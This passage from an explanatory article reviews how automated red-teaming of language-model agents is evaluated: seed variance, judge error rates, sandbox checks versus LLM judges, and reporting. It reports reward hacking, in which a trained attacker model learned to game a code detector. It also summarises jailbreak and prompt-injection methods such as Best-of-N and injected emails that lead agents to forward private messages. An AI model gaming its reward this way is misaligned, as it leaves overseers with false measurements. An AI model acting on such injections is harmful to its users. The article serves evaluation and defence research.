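A team that tried only seed 42 would conclude that the detailed rule finds eight times as much as the other rule. Without that seed, the two rules have the same average. The findings are only detector alerts, and Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70 to 90% of alerts across their experiments were false.

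The paper suggests that the averages settled after three or four seeds, but notes that only one order was checked. Seed 42 came first in that order. If it had come last, the average for the detailed rule would have been 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after five.

The same seed also weakens the conclusion that rewarding the search for apparent progress did harm. Adding the rewards cut the number of findings from 16 to 1, but the 16 came from seed 42. The other four seeds produced between zero and four findings without rewards, so a single finding was not unusual. The drop in tool calls, from 84 to 7, is better evidence that the rewards changed the search. In a separate test, rewards alone produced 18 findings, none of which was a verified attack.

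Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Three short runs of a simple agent with the same seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings, probably because the target's replies varied.

Some searches are more stable than this. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive attacks with three seeds each on four target models. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 5.8 percentage points, and the same method had the higher average on all four models. Each run covered 81 pairs of task and attacker goal, which averages out much of the luck, whereas Bhatt and colleagues counted a handful of alerts from 90-second searches. A swap test on a search needs several seeds for each version, because otherwise a lucky run could be mistaken for a better generator or selector.

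### What a wrong verdict does at each stage

A judge's verdicts can vary too. *The Great Pretender* tested jailbreaks on chat models and counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a verdict of "harmful" ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it came from inconsistent judging. These figures are rough because the test used only ten prompts.

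Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Suppose the email assistant warns its user about an injection and quotes it, and the judge mistakes the quotation for obedience. This false success affects every stage:

- In generation, the attacker writes more attacks like it.
- In selection, the pipeline keeps it in place of an attack that works, or stops searching.
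- In the report, the task counts as broken. If someone reruns the attack and it fails, the selector gets the blame for a poor choice.

Now suppose the assistant forwards the private message but changes the subject line, and a strict check records a failure. The attacker abandons a good idea, the selector discards a working attack, and the report lists the task among those with no working candidate, this time wrongly attributing the failure to the generator.

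Small judge error rates add up when each task has many candidates. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attacks, and its errors are independent, a task with ten failed candidates has an 18% chance of at least one false success. Of 60 such tasks with no working attack, about 11 would appear to have one that the selector missed.

Yin and colleagues checked PISmith's judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two human annotators on 200 cases. The judge agreed with the annotators on 196 cases and marked failed attacks as successes in the other four. Yin and colleagues concluded that the judge was wrong on at most 2% of failed attacks, but they divided the four errors by all 200 cases. The sample also included real successes, so the error rate on failed attacks must be higher.

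Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how judge errors change a success rate:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't make the reported rates for two targets comparable, and the same problem can arise when comparing two attackers.

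Real judges differ by much more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a trained safety classifier detected 97.4% of real successes, and 83.5% of the successes it reported were real. Three general-purpose models detected only 6% to 65% of real successes. On a set of attacks with 100 real successes, the classifier would report about 117, including false positives, and the least sensitive model would report about seven.

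### When an attacker exploits the judge

The more candidates a search tries, the more false successes it can collect. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 chat replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful. One of the five attacks tested, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

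Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. Ordinary replies should be easier to judge, since this sample excluded every refusal that the first judge recognised. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for a task before counting it as broken. Using several judges helped less, because they sometimes all agreed on the wrong answer.

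Training can teach an attacker to exploit such errors, which is called reward hacking. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a team at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B on one goal at a time. The reward came from a detector in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes". These requests often produced code, which earned the reward whether or not it was harmful.

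The team then trained one attacker on 15 goals. A larger model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, and a judge model used them to score the replies. They found no significant reward hacking in this version. They credit the detailed attack instructions and the varied judging questions, which would make it harder for one trick to satisfy every judge.

On the training goals, the attacker succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. For six new goals, the team used garak's detectors instead of the judge model, and the success rate was 29%, up from 21%. Because the goals and the judge changed together, it isn't clear how much of the drop from 85% to 29% came from the attacker doing worse on new goals and how much from the change of judge. Scoring the same replies with both judges would help separate the two effects.

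Some new goals had a success rate of zero both before and after training because the attacker's instructions didn't match what the detector checked for. For example, one detector checked for an image whose web address contained private data, but the attacker's instructions didn't always mention an image. A stronger attacker with the same instructions would probably fail too, even though these zeros look like a sign of weak generation.

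The detectors also produced false positives and false negatives. Some targets refused the harmful request but supplied related code, which could count as a success. Others wrote code in PowerShell, which the detector could not recognise.

The judge also affected which version of the attacker the team chose, because they picked the one that did best on the training goals according to the judge model. Another version succeeded 37.8% of the time on the new goals, about eight points more than the chosen one. That version would need a fresh test, since it stands out only for its score on the new goals.

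One check for reward hacking is to grade the final attacks with judges that were not used in training. *Red-Bandit* (2025) trained its attackers with Llama Guard and evaluated them with independent judges. It treats the attackers' continued success as evidence against reward hacking, though this evidence is weaker if the judges share Llama Guard's blind spots.

### Language-model judges and checks of the final state

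With agents, a program can often check what happened. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with a language model's judgment on 12,000 cases, which covered 600 tasks, five models and four sets of safety instructions. In one test, a language model read the agent's final response and judged whether it went along with the attack. In the other, the agent had working tools in a sandbox, and programs checked for harmful changes to files, emails, databases and other data.

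The language-model judge flagged 1,834 cases and the sandbox checks found harm in 347, but only 56 cases appeared in both groups. The judge passed the other 291 harmful cases as safe. These may not all be judging errors, because each test ran the model separately and only the sandbox test gave it working tools. But the small overlap shows that an agent's written response poorly predicts what it will do with working tools.

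Checks of the final state can also miss harm, because an agent can read a password and repeat it in a reply without changing anything in the environment. Strict checks can hide partial successes. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a transfer to the wrong account fails AgentDojo's check even if the injection persuaded the agent to send money, so the study also reports a relaxed success rate that includes such attempts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined relied mainly on yes-or-no matching.

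Several newer benchmarks combine the two methods. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents in Android apps, checks the final state first and uses a language model only for runs that remain ambiguous. A human expert agreed with the model on 70 of 76 such runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected content before it stopped.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses its judge more narrowly. Programs check the agent's tool calls and emails. If success depends on free text, the programs extract the relevant part, such as the body of an email, and the judge answers one question about it. The judge doesn't see the rest of the run, so a misleading explanation elsewhere can't affect its answer. The majority of three answers decides the verdict, but the repeats probably add little, since answers at temperature zero should nearly always agree.

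*INFUSE* (2026) uses a program to check the final state, a language model to read the full record, and separate rules for each type of attack. It instructs the model not to count an attack as a success when the agent only notices or quotes the injection, which addresses the email assistant's false success. Keeping the three verdicts separate also lets an evaluator have a person check the runs where they differ.

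### What another evaluator needs to know

To repeat a diagnosis of generation and selection, another evaluator needs:

- the tasks, the exact version and settings of the target, and what the attacker could see and edit
- the number of candidates per task, the order in which the attacker wrote them, and the total number of target runs, including repeats
- the number of trials per candidate, and which trials chose the winner and which tested it
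- the result for every seed, including searches that found nothing
- the definition of success, and whether a task counts as broken after one success in k attempts or only after k successes in a row
- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, what it could see, and whether it also guided the search
- the judge's rates of false successes and false failures on human-labelled cases, separately for each target and attack method

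The most useful addition is the raw record, with one row per trial of each candidate and the judge's verdict, so that other evaluators can reuse the pool. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparisons because the logged data from earlier studies were not detailed enough.
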